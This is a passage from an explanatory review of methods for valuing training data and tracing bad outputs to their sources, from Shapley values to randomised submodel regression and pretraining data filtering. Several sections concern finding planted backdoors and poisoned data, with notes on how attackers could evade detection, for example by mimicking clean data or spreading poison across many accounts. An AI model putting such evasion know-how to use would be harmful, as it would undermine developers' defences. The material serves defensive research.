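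In-run values make it practical to score training data by its effect on a chosen behaviour of a language model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase training texts and used the results as validation data. Out of about 320,000 texts, the original ranked first for a light paraphrase and about 32nd for a heavy one. For a new text on a similar topic, it ranked about 142nd to 146th, while a keyword search ranked it almost 21,000th. A developer could use a suspicious output as the validation data, but, as with tracing, would need to have one first.

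LAVA also avoids the problem, because it compares the data directly without using accuracy. Just and colleagues tested it on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 by deleting the lowest-valued ones first. The precision figures in the table are derived from their results.

| Planted fault | Bad pictures | Pictures deleted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong random noise | 12,500 | Under 15,000 | 100% | Over 83% |
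| Random labels (with only 2,000 validation pictures) | 12,500 | 25,000 | 80% | 40% |
| Backdoor with changed labels | 2,500 | 10,000 | At least 80% | At least 20% |
| Frogs blended with one cat picture | 50 | 11,000 | 80% | 0.4% |

The backdoored pictures were relatively easy to find because they were labeled "airplane" but looked nothing like the clean airplanes. With the other methods, except one version of TracIn, the team had to delete over 13,000 pictures before retrained models resisted the backdoor. The blended frogs kept their correct label and made up only 0.1% of the data. Deleting 11,000 pictures at random would have removed 22% of the blended frogs, so LAVA did better than chance, but a person reviewing its list would have to check about 275 pictures for each poisoned one.

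When the team hid pictures of deer among pictures of trucks, 94% of the first 500 pictures the same method flagged were bad, compared with about 46% when they hid cats among dogs. Just and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could get past LAVA with poison that closely resembles clean data. Comparing distributions therefore works best on poison that doesn't match its label, and fails in the same cases as other screening methods.

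If valuation turns up some poisoned pictures, *2D-OOB* (2024) can help find the trigger. It extends Data-OOB to score each part of an example separately. On pictures with two common kinds of backdoor, the highest-scoring areas marked where the trigger was. A developer could then add that trigger to validation pictures and measure the backdoor directly.

### Values for language models

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so recent methods avoid it. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) divides these methods into efficient approximations and substitutes that need no training. One approximation trains a simple classifier on the language model's internal representations and transfers the classifier's Shapley values to the original data.

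Wang, Mittal and colleagues used in-run values to clean a pretraining dataset. They trained a small GPT-2 model on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection that its creators had already filtered. About 16% of the texts had negative values. After the team removed these and trained again, the model reached the same test loss in around 25% fewer steps. Only later models trained on the same collection benefit, because the first run has to use all the data. Some of the removed texts were low-quality, but others may only have differed from the validation data, so a text with a negative value isn't necessarily bad.

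Those calculations assumed plain gradient descent, in which each step follows the current gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that also uses past gradients. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Adam in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, keeping about 95% of normal training speed on GPT-2. They valued 5,000 film-review snippets and removed the lowest-valued tenth. Accuracy after retraining was 88.8%, compared with 87.0% after random removal and 85.6% after removing the highest-valued tenth. When they removed the lowest-valued fifth, the advantage over random removal was only 0.35 percentage points, or about three of the 872 test examples.

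Other work concerns preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers to teach a model how to behave. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) trains models on single items and calculates from them how combinations would score, which avoids training on every combination. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) uses the language model's own predictions instead of retraining. In HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, models disagreed with the human choice in 73% to 83% of confirmed labelling errors. To work out what share of disagreements are real errors, a developer also needs to know how often the models disagree with correct choices. These experiments covered mistakes and unhelpful data, but a model that has already learned a backdoor might well agree with the poisoned examples.

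### Values that change with the run, the model and the validation data

Wang and Jia valued the same 20 CIFAR-10 pictures five times, changing only the random choices made during training. Five of the pictures were mislabelled. The average correlation between the resulting rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. A developer could therefore predict almost nothing about one Shapley calculation's list of worst examples from another's. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise but multiplies the computation. Banzhaf values are much more stable, but they can still be inaccurate, as the 22% recall on CIFAR-10 shows.

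The choice of optimiser also affects the scores. Ding and colleagues calculated Shapley values by retraining with plain gradient descent and again with Adam, and the two sets had a correlation of only 0.06. They also repeated the paraphrase test on a smaller model with about 1,000 training texts. Even when the validation text copied part of a training text, the plain version of in-run Shapley ranked the original 166th on average, while the Adam version ranked it third or fourth.

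Noise in the validation data shifts the values towards zero. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) found this in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* when they added random noise to validation examples and recalculated nearest-neighbour Shapley values. Fewer of the values were positive, so a developer who deleted everything without a positive value would delete more training data because the validation data was noisier. Their correction brings the values closer to the originals, but it needs a clean version of the validation data for comparison.

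Valuing whole sources takes less computation, but the choice of model still affects the ranking. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres for predicting ten cancers with three kinds of model. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the centres was between 0.32 and 0.52, and for one cancer it was −0.17. In a separate test on colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. They found that age, the strongest predictor elsewhere, did not distinguish diagnosed from healthy patients there. They suspect that Nottingham's patients differed from the general population, in which case the records could be accurate.

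## Randomised retraining experiments: finding the responsible sources

Removing any one poisoned example usually leaves a backdoor in place, so Lin and colleagues train submodels on random subsets of the data, some of which lack most of the poison. Their method works on whole sources as well as single examples, and they prove that the number of submodels can grow with the logarithm of the number of sources.

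In the team's CIFAR-10 dataset with 50 poisoned pictures, the backdoor survived the loss of a random half of the data, but submodels trained on very small subsets did not give the attacker's answer. Adding one poisoned picture makes a difference only in between, at roughly 10% to 50% of the data. A defender doesn't know that range in advance, so the subsets have to vary in size:

1. Pick a probability p at random from a short list, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
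2. Include each source with probability p, and train a submodel on the included sources.
3. Repeat until there are M submodels.
4. Give each submodel the input that led to the bad output, and record how strongly it favours the same output, from 0 to 1.
5. Fit a regression that predicts this score from which sources were present, and flag the sources with large positive coefficients.

The first three steps don't depend on the bad output, so a developer can store the submodels and reuse them. Running a batch of 40 suspicious inputs through 739 stored submodels took 22 minutes on one graphics processor.

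### The average marginal effect

The regression estimates each source's average marginal effect (AME), which is the average change in the score from adding the source to a random subset of the others:

AMEₙ = average of [U(S with n) − U(S)]

Here n is the source, and U(S) is the score of a submodel trained on the subset S. The average covers every p on the list. If p were drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, the AME would be the Shapley value.

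In the earlier made-up example of redundant poison, with 20 poisoned examples and the four probabilities above, each poisoned example has an AME of 4.0 percentage points and a leave-one-out effect of 0.3 points. With 50 poisoned examples, the AME is 0.8 points and the leave-one-out effect is close to zero.

The regression estimates every AME from the same submodels. If p were always one half, the AME would be the Banzhaf value, and comparing average scores with and without a source would be enough to estimate it.

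When p varies, a source is more likely to be present if many others are too. The regression corrects for this by coding presence as 1/p and absence as −1/(1 − p). For any p, the average code is

p × 1/p − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 0

so the codes of different sources are uncorrelated. Multiplying a source's code by the score and averaging gives the average score with the source minus the average score without it. Averaging over the list of probabilities then gives the AME. Lin and colleagues prove that the coefficients of the best-fitting regression equal the AMEs, apart from a known scaling factor, even if the effects of different sources don't simply add up.

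### How many submodels the theorem requires

If there are fewer submodels than sources, ordinary regression has infinitely many equally good solutions. The team uses LASSO, a kind of regression that minimises

squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

The penalty, λ, sets most coefficients to exactly zero, which suits a problem where few sources are responsible. Suppose that only k of N sources have an AME other than zero. If M is at least k(1 + log(N/k)), then with a suitable λ and high probability, the total error in the scaled AMEs is at most

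C × √(k log N / M)

where the total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. C depends on the list of probabilities and the required confidence, but not on N or k. For a fixed error, the number of submodels therefore grows as k log N. Halving the error takes four times as many.

A fixed error may be too large when many sources cause the same output, because the effect is divided among them. Fifty equally responsible sources would each have an AME of roughly 0.02, so the permitted error has to shrink as k grows. The number of submodels required for the guarantee then grows more like k² log N, which is still logarithmic in N. The proof doesn't give a practical value for C, so only experiments can show how many submodels are enough.

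### Dummy sources that limit false alarms

Even a harmless source can get a positive coefficient by chance. To decide how large a coefficient has to be, Lin and colleagues use knockoffs, which are dummy sources. Each real source gets a dummy that is "present" with the same probability p but contains no data, so it can't affect any submodel. The regression includes both, and each real source gets the score

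W = max(real coefficient, 0) − max(dummy coefficient, 0)

A harmless source is about as likely to rank below its dummy as above it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are false alarms. If 40 sources score above 0.01 and two score below −0.01, about two of the 40, or 5%, are probably false alarms. The developer chooses an acceptable share of false alarms, q, and uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimated share at or below q. The formal guarantee covers a slightly relaxed version of the false discovery rate.

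The team usually set q to zero, which means raising the threshold until no dummy wins by that much. In the CIFAR-10 test with 50 poisoned pictures and fine-tuned submodels, this raised precision from 76% to 97.5% and lowered recall only from 90% to 87%.

### Results and the hidden constant

Lin and colleagues report the number of submodels as a multiple, c, of k log₂ N, which the table converts to M = c × k × log₂ N. The team trained every submodel from scratch in the first four rows and fine-tuned the full model on each subset in the others.

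| Dataset | Items (N) | Bad items (k) | c | Submodels (M) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, subtly altered pictures | 4,960 | 10 | 8 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, visible trigger | 50,000 | 50 | 16 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, visible trigger | 49,970 | 20 | 8 | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| Handwritten digits, by writer | 3,578 | 10 | 16 | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
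| CIFAR-10, visible trigger | 50,000 | 50 | 24 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, visible trigger | 49,970 | 20 | 48 | 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet, by web address | 5,025 | 5 | 12 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon book reviews | 1,000 | 11 | 24 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The ImageNet result is the most encouraging for a developer with many sources. The five bad web addresses supplied only 100 of about 1.2 million pictures, or one in 12,000, a far smaller share than in most tests of screening methods. With one submodel for every seven sources, the method found about four of the five on average and flagged no clean sources.

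The book reviews came from about 307,000 users, but the team grouped most users at random, so only seven of the 1,000 sources were single users. Finding the 11 bad sources required training about 2,600 submodels, or 2.6 per source. Leave-one-out retraining would have needed only 1,001 runs, although it might have missed sources that made one another redundant.

Logarithmic growth therefore saves nothing if N is small. With 11 bad sources and c at 24, the method uses fewer submodels than there are sources only when there are more than about 3,100 sources. For a million sources it would need about 5,300 submodels if c stays the same. The theoretical minimum for yes-or-no group testing is 55 tests for the ImageNet problem and 85 for the book reviews, so the method used about 13 and 31 times as many. Some of the gap is probably due to noise in the scores and to the many subsets that contain either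 far too little poison for the backdoor or far more than it needs.

In the experiments, the team knew k and could use it to choose M. A developer wouldn't know k, but could keep adding submodels until the list of flagged sources stopped growing. With knockoffs, precision stayed high even when there were too few submodels, and only recall fell. An attacker can increase k by spreading poison over more accounts. Ten times as many bad sources would require at least ten times as many submodels.

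Finding about half the poisoned pictures may not be enough to remove a backdoor. A recall of 54.4% leaves about 23 of 50 poisoned pictures in the training data, and the same kind of attack worked with 20. The developer would have to delete the flagged pictures, retrain, and repeat the search if the backdoor still worked.

Simpler versions of the method did much worse. When every subset contained about half the data, recall was 3.2% for the 50 poisoned pictures and 7.8% for the handwritten digits. Comparing average scores with and without each source, instead of fitting a regression, gave a precision of 5.6% on the book reviews, versus 97.9% for LASSO at the same recall. No single value of p was best even within one dataset. For one bad output, the method identified 55% of the poison using subsets with 40% of the data and none using subsets with 60%, but for another output the larger subsets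 worked better.

### Bad users inside larger groups

Sources often contain smaller sources, such as the users of a website. To search both levels with one set of submodels, Lin and colleagues include each large source with probability p₁, then each member of an included source with probability p₂. They use one regression to find the responsible large sources and a second, restricted to the members of those sources, to find the responsible members. The restriction leaves far fewer coefficients to estimate.

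They tested this on all 307,159 Amazon users, divided by the date of their first review into 308 groups of up to 1,000. Fifteen users were malicious, ten in one group and five in another. With 1,588 submodels, the two-level method found 60% of the malicious users with almost no false alarms. The ordinary method found none with the same number of submodels. Leave-one-out retraining would have taken more than 300,000 runs.

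The first stage was easier because the 15 malicious users were concentrated in two groups. Grouping users by date makes sense if an attacker opens many accounts at once. If the 15 accounts had been in 15 different groups, the first regression would have had to find 15 bad groups among 308, and the second would have covered about 15,000 users instead of 2,000.

### Comparison with a clustering detector

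The team also tested SCAn, a detector that looks for clusters in a model's internal representations. SCAn needs a set of examples known to be clean, but no submodels. It beat the AME method on the handwritten digits and ImageNet, which had 6,600 and 100 poisoned examples respectively, finding every bad source without any false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the team tried two attacks, with 50 and 20 poisoned pictures, and SCAn's precision was very low because it flagged many clean pictures. It began to work when the researchers increased the number of poisoned pictures to 104 for the first attack and 300 for the second.

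SCAn also can't tell which poison caused which output. When three attacks each contributed 20 pictures, it put nearly all the poisoned pictures in one group, along with many clean ones. Starting from a bad output, the AME method picked out the pictures from the attack that caused it with 96% to 97% precision and 66% to 90% recall. A developer could reasonably try a clustering detector first and train submodels if it fails, or to find out who was responsible for a particular output.

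### Fine-tuned submodels

Fine-tuning a submodel took 7.9 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 108.5 seconds for training one from scratch. For the 50 poisoned pictures, the 18,700 fine-tuned submodels in the table therefore took about 41 hours of computing. The 12,500 trained from scratch took almost 16 days and gave lower recall.

But a fine-tuned submodel starts from a model that already has the backdoor, so fine-tuning has to remove the backdoor when the subset contains no poison. Even a little poison left in the subset can prevent this. The team therefore used smaller subsets, with p between 1% and 50%, and usually set the learning rate high enough that most submodels lost about 20% of their accuracy.

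This didn't always work. With 20 poisoned pictures and 2,500 submodels, recall was 58.8% when the submodels were trained from scratch and 0.8% when they were fine-tuned. Using six times as many fine-tuned submodels raised the fine-tuned recall to 64.8%. Language models could have the same problem, since the Pythia backdoors described earlier faded only slowly during further training on clean data.

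Fine-tuning would also save less money on language models. The team fine-tuned each ImageNet submodel for about one pass through its subset, so all 740 together made the equivalent of about 186 passes through the full dataset. This costs much less than training 740 image models for many passes each. Language models see most of their pretraining data only once, so 186 passes would cost about as much as 186 pretraining runs, or about $500 million at Olmo 3's price.

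### Datamodels

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) also train submodels on random subsets and fit a LASSO regression, but they aim to predict how a model would behave if trained on any chosen subset. A datamodel is the fitted formula for one input. It adds up the weights of the training examples in the subset, as in Khaddaj and colleagues' backdoor detector.

For CIFAR-10, the team trained 300,000 submodels on random halves of the data and 1.5 million on random tenths. These counts are 24 and 120 times the number of submodels that Lin and colleagues trained from scratch to look for 50 poisoned images in the same dataset. Each half-size submodel took 17 seconds to train, so a machine with eight graphics processors could train all 300,000 in about a week.

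Ilyas and colleagues tested the datamodel's predictions by removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 pictures, retraining, and measuring the change in the model's output. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96, so a sum of separate weights can describe the effect of removing a group well, at least for ordinary pictures. The sparsity penalty also greatly reduced the computation needed, because 10,000 submodels with a well-chosen penalty gave better predictions than 300,000 without one.

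Datamodels can also be used to estimate how many training examples an ordinary prediction depends on. For about half of 300 test pictures, removing 250 or fewer specific training pictures was enough to make the model misclassify the test picture, and for a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The researchers confirmed over 90% of these estimates by retraining. But a small group that can overturn a prediction isn't necessarily the only group that influences it. When Lin and colleagues applied their method to 39 ordinary CIFAR-10 predictions, the regression failed to finish within an hour for four of them, possibly because no small set of pictures was responsible.

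### When many sources matter

The k log N result is least useful for general quality, because almost every source affects a model's accuracy, so k is large. Jiang and colleagues found the AME close to random at finding wrong labels, using 1,000 submodels for 1,000 training examples. If 10% of the labels are wrong, k log₂ N is about 1,000 for those examples alone, and the values of c in the table would require 8,000 to 48,000 submodels. The correctly labelled examples also affect accuracy, so the true k is larger. *LossVal* also reports low scores for the AME on noisy data, generally below 0.1, compared with about 0.2 or more for Data-OOB. *Data Valuation by Fusing Global and Local Statistical Information* (2024) describes the AME as poor at finding wrong labels.

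Developers choosing a data mixture for a language model face the same difficulty. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used for Olmo 3 and finds that the number of submodels has to grow in proportion to the number of sources. It uses about three submodels per source, which is practical for 24 topics but not for millions of websites.

The choice of subsets also matters. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) divided web text into 288 sources by topic and format and trained 1,024 submodels, each with almost every source either absent or at its maximum permitted share. A simple linear formula predicted the results well. With the more common approach of varying the shares around their natural values, no formula they tried produced predictions that had a rank correlation above 0.39 with the actual results, because the submodels were too similar to one another.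 The in-or-out design gave better predictions even with half as many submodels.

A linear formula can still miss interactions, such as two sources that are useful only together. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) replaces it with a nonlinear one that compares whole subsets. Across several kinds of task, its scores had a 25% higher correlation with leave-one-out effects than those of earlier methods. It also estimates each subset's result from gradients instead of retraining, with an error of about 2% or less on models of up to 34 billion parameters. But matching leave-one-out effects is a poor test of whether a method can find redundant poison, and the experiments didn't include a planted backdoor.

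### Language models without full retraining

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) keeps the random subsets and the sparse regression but replaces each submodel with a small learned adjustment to the original model's internal activity, meant to imitate the effect of training on one subset. With 1,000 subsets, the method scored about 11.4 million pretraining examples for a 1.38-billion-parameter model. The whole calculation took 9.9 hours on one GPU for 500 test inputs.

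To check the scores, the team compared the predicted effects with the actual effects of retraining on 256 subsets. The average rank correlation was 0.17, which was higher than any other method they tested achieved but far too low to justify blaming a particular source.

The 1,000 subsets Dagli and colleagues used in pretraining may also be too few to find poisoned documents. They chose that number because k log(N/k) is about 617 when k, the number of examples that matter, is 50. For 250 poisoned documents it would be about 2,700, before multiplying by any constant. They cite as support that the regression typically gave about 55 pretraining examples a nonzero score, but LASSO is designed to return few such examples, so this is weak evidence that only 55 mattered. In fine-tuning, between about 17,000 and 81,000 examples had nonzero scores, roughly a third of each dataset. The team used at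 most 100 subsets there, which is far too few to estimate so many effects reliably.

They also tested STRIDE on finding exam questions that had leaked into the training data. An existing gradient-based method found 62% of the leaked questions, and adding STRIDE's scores raised this to 74%, compared with 1% for random choice. A text-similarity model found more, but it did about as well on questions the trained model hadn't memorised, so it was detecting copies rather than their effect on the trained model. For pretraining data, *GRASP* (2026) instead models how training examples affect one another, and it predicts the ranking of real retraining results better than methods that ignore these interactions.

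Actual retraining takes less computation if the submodels can be small. Judging by parameters times tokens, training the 1,024 submodels in the *LinMix* experiment took almost four times as much computation as training the 1-billion-parameter model they were meant to improve, but would take less than a thousandth as much as training Olmo 3. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changes in training data generally have very similar effects on large models and on models up to 175 times smaller, but that the effects on models 370 times smaller were poor predictors of the effects on large ones. In the *Olmix* experiments, mixture rankings from models with 15 million parameters or more were similar to those from 1-billion-parameter models, but rankings from 1-million-parameter models were unreliable.

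These comparisons used ordinary data. A small submodel could replace a large one in a search for poison only if the same documents created the backdoor in both. The gibberish experiments are encouraging because 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor at every model size tested. But the small submodel would have to train on all the text from its chosen sources, not just a sample.

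## Pretraining comparisons: finding low-quality sources for language models

Nearly every source affects a language model's general ability a little, so searching for a few bad ones doesn't help. Developers instead train small models that differ only in their data, compare their scores on benchmarks (standard tests), and keep the data that improves the scores.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a 15-trillion-token dataset from Common Crawl this way. For each decision, such as whether to apply a filter, they usually trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on about 28 billion tokens from each version of the data. They trained two models per version, on different random samples, and averaged the scores. They chose benchmarks on which models this small did better than guessing, improved steadily during training, and scored about the same when trained on different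 samples of the same dataset. The project took over 70 models and 80,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $160,000 at the rental price used for Olmo 3.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned the method into a public competition. Participants all use the same training program and may change only the data, most of which comes from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. The organisers ran 416 experiments themselves, using models with 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main score is an average over 22 tests, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect answers.

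### Rules and duplicates

Olmo 3's web data, the largest part of the Dolma 3 collection, was filtered with rules much like those of DataComp-LM. The table gives the share of the original pages that each step removed, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

| Step | Pages removed | Share of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklisted web addresses | 0.9% | 2% |
| Too short or too long | 40.4% | 8% |
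| Too many symbols | 22.1% | 4% |
| Repetition within the page | 12.5% | 31% |
| Boilerplate lines, such as "items in cart" | 2.8% | 10% |
| Not in English | 2.4% | 14% |
| Odd sentences, such as many capitalised words | 3.7% | 6% |
| Quality classifiers (scoring only) | 0% | 25% |

All of this cost about $11,300, less than 0.5% of the cost of training the model. Each page is counted only under the first rule it breaks, so the 2.4% for the English filter is not the share of the crawl in other languages.

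The amount of text a rule removes is also a poor guide to how much it helps. Penedo and colleagues tested the rules used to build C4, an older web dataset, on a sentence-completion benchmark. Dropping every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark gave the largest gain of any single rule but removed around 30% of the text. The other rules together gave a larger gain and removed only about 7%.

Developers introduce some low-quality text themselves through the way they extract text from web pages. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version of each page, which tends to include menus and other clutter. In DataComp-LM, models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 20.7 when trained on that text, and 24.1 or 24.5 when trained on text extracted from the same crawl with better programs. No quality filter in a later test at that model size raised the score as much, so a developer who uses the ready-made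 text might reject good sites for faults that the extraction introduced.

Removing duplicates can also lower the quality of the data. Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all 96 snapshots of the crawl, starting with the newest, which deleted as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. The resulting models were hardly better than models trained with the duplicates left in. To find out why, the team trained one model on the tenth of a 2013 snapshot that had survived and another on the text that had been removed. The second model did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages stay online for years and reappear in later snapshots, while junk often appears once. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced better models.

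The Olmo 3 team did remove copies across the whole crawl, but then repeated the pages with the highest quality scores.

### Training a quality classifier

The classifier that produces those scores is usually fastText, a simple program that adds up learned weights for words and short phrases. The developer collects some text that seems good, takes a random sample of web pages, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart, so nobody has to label bad pages. A page's score measures how closely its wording resembles the good examples.

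The DataComp-LM team trained its classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were good examples, taken from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team compared the classifier with other filters by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the data each one kept.

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
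| Keep pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Remove pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier that uses embeddings | 27.2 |
| Ask a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
| Keep text that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| Keep text where the right word is among the model's top guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The team had too little computing power to study variation between runs properly, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The choice of good examples made a bigger difference. At 6.9 billion parameters, using the instructions and explanations as good examples gave a score of 41.0, while using Wikipedia gave 35.7. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

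Other developers have changed the classifier or the examples used to train it. The good examples for Olmo 3's classifier also include two collections of chatbot conversations. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DataComp-LM classifier with another one, whose good examples include AI-written text and pages that a language model rated as educational. FineWeb-Edu is the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb that a linear regression on embeddings rated highest for educational value, according to *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025). Penedo and colleagues report that models trained on FineWeb-Edu do much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

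Classifiers like these are cheap to run. Scoring took a quarter of the machine time in the Olmo 3 table, or about $2,800. Selecting pages by influence score costs much more, so it has to produce larger gains to be worthwhile. In the comparison by Jiao and colleagues described earlier, selecting by gradients barely beat random selection and used 11 times as much computation. With the same total budget, a developer could train for much longer on randomly selected text, which would probably improve the model more.

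### Quality or taste

Such a classifier may favor a particular style of writing rather than measure quality. A court record, a poem or a post in dialect could get a low score because it doesn't read like an explanation on Reddit. The DataComp-LM results give this objection some support. Changing the good examples changed the outcome a lot, and the team found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for picking training data. Models trained on its filtered data were also weaker at code and mathematics, which the team attributes to its focus on language understanding.

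Defenders of the filters can cite *InfoLaw* (2026), in which the low-scoring pages were mostly advertisements and text with little information. The paper also reports that a 1.2-billion-parameter model did better on four benchmarks with FineWeb-Edu's top 20% of pages than with a random sample, and better still with the top 5%. The DataComp-LM team found that models trained on its data could still improve with instruction tuning, which suggests that a classifier trained on instructions does more than give the model a head start on that tuning.

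The Olmo 3 pipeline tries to limit the problem by sorting pages into 24 topics before ranking them, so that it ranks a poem against other literature and not against chemistry lessons. This helps only to the extent that the topic labels are right. The classifier agreed with the reference labels on 76% of test pages and found only 57.5% of the adult content. The pipeline also discards the lowest-scoring 40% of every topic. The filters improve benchmark scores, but this doesn't establish that the discarded text was useless for everything else.

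### From one source to every mixture

Language-model developers can test a source by leaving it out and retraining, which they call "ablation". This takes one training run per source, plus one on all the data, and the result depends on what else is in the training set. The DataComp-LM team replaced a third of its training text with Wikipedia, books, code, scientific papers and technical questions and answers. This raised the score by 2.2 points when the rest was C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the rest was the team's own filtered web text, a better dataset.

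Testing every combination of 24 topics would take almost 17 million runs, even if each topic were either included in full or left out. In practice, the developer also has to choose how much of each to include.

Ettinger and colleagues evaluated sources for the later stages of training with a short test that avoids pretraining a new model each time. They took a partly trained model, continued its training on 5 billion tokens from the new source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared it with a copy trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They examined 25 mathematics sources in 80 short runs, some with variations on this design, and kept the best five. One set of computer-generated problems and solutions raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by about 13 points but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2. They then tested promising sources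 together in five rounds of larger runs.

### Predicting mixtures from small models

Regression makes it possible to estimate the effect of mixtures that nobody has trained on. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, did this for 17 sources:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures, some with almost nothing but one source.
2. Train a tiny model on each mixture.
3. Fit a formula that predicts a model's loss from the share of each source.
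4. Use the formula to predict the result of many more mixtures, which takes seconds per million, and average the best 100.

Training all 512 models took about 2% of the computation needed to train one model with a billion parameters. When the team trained 64 billion-parameter models on new mixtures, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. With a fixed budget, training more small models helped more than training each one longer. Ordinary web text was also more closely associated with good benchmark scores than Wikipedia, which developers had long treated as especially good data.

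Liu and colleagues say their small models have one million parameters. Chen and colleagues found models of that size unreliable. They explain the disagreement by noting that the models in the public RegMix code have closer to 15 million parameters. They also compared how many runs other methods use.

| Method | Sources | Small models | Models per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 17 | 512 | 30 |
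| ADMIRE-BayesOpt, which picks each mixture after seeing earlier results | 17 | 101 | 6 |
| CLIMB, which searches in several rounds | 21 | 112 | 5 |
| Data Mixing Laws | 7 | 20 | 3 |
| Olmix, at its recommended minimum | 24 | 75 | 3 |

Some earlier researchers had assumed that the number of runs must grow with the square of the number of sources. Chen and colleagues tested this with 6, 12, 18 and 24 sources. For each benchmark, their formula is

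predicted loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

where pᵢ is the share of source i, and m is the number of sources. The formula has m + 1 unknown numbers, so at least m + 1 runs are necessary. With 3(m + 1) runs, the chosen mixture was almost as good as the best one found, whatever the number of sources. One set of runs serves every benchmark.

The Olmo 3 team trained about five small models per source, or 120 models for 24 topics. Together, these used about 0.006% of the computation of the full pretraining run. Treating each of the 480 combinations of topic and quality level as a separate source would have required 2,400 models, so the team searched only over topics and used a smooth curve to decide how often to repeat pages at each quality level.

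For a million websites, training all the small models would take about 1.5 times as much computation as pretraining Olmo 3, and each model would train on an average of only 3,000 tokens from each site.

### Reusing old results and merging models

Developers keep adding and revising sources, and recalculating the mixture from scratch each time wastes most of the earlier work. Chen and colleagues freeze the proportions among the unchanged sources and treat them as one source. Calculating a mixture takes three training runs per source plus three more, so 64 sources need 195 runs. If only one source is new, the calculation has just two sources and needs nine runs. Over five updates, this reuse kept 95% of the improvement from full recalculation with 74% fewer runs. It works less well when old and new sources affect the same abilities, because adding a new source then changes the best amount of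 an old one.

Another way to test many mixtures is to train one model per source and average the models' parameters. To approximate a model trained on 70% web text and 30% mathematics, the developer multiplies the web model's parameters by 0.7 and the mathematics model's by 0.3, then adds them. This works only if the models start from the same partly trained model and their parameters don't change much from that starting point.

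In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained seven such models on 30 billion tokens each and merged them in 112 different proportions. To check the results, they trained 96 models on real mixtures, and the two sets of rankings had a correlation of 0.81. Merging took 211 billion tokens, while training 112 separate models to reach about the same accuracy took 1,344 billion. Among the best quarter of mixtures the correlation was only 0.59, and on tests of general language it was zero. Merging is therefore better at ruling out poor mixtures than at choosing between good ones.

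It also still takes one training run per source, and the team used models with 1.7 billion parameters. Using it on 24 topics would take about 180 times as much computation as training 75 of Olmix's small models. The team argues that the extra computation is justified because tiny models poorly predict performance on mathematics and code. *MergeMix* (2026) applies merging to the shorter stage of training that follows pretraining.

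### How well small runs predict large ones

All these methods assume that if a dataset is better for a small model, it is also better for a large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on 25 datasets. They used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each, for 1,050 models in total. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced better billion-parameter models, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

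Models with 150 million parameters made the right decision for about 80% of the 300 pairs, at about 2% of the computation. About 60 decisions were wrong, compared with about 150 if guessing. Eight methods that fitted a trend to several model sizes and extrapolated it were no more accurate for the same computation.

The 80% is an average over all pairs of datasets, and many pairs contain very different datasets. A few of the datasets were versions of one collection with a part removed, such as its code or its Reddit posts. These versions share most of their text, so choosing between them is probably harder than average.

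Accuracy also depended on the benchmark. Small models predicted the results of an easy science test with 0.001% of the computation, but were little better than guessing on a set of yes-or-no questions. Measuring the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, helped a great deal. With this measure, models that used 0.01% of the computation predicted over 80% of the decisions on several benchmarks, including two programming benchmarks. The measure did not help with two mathematics benchmarks.

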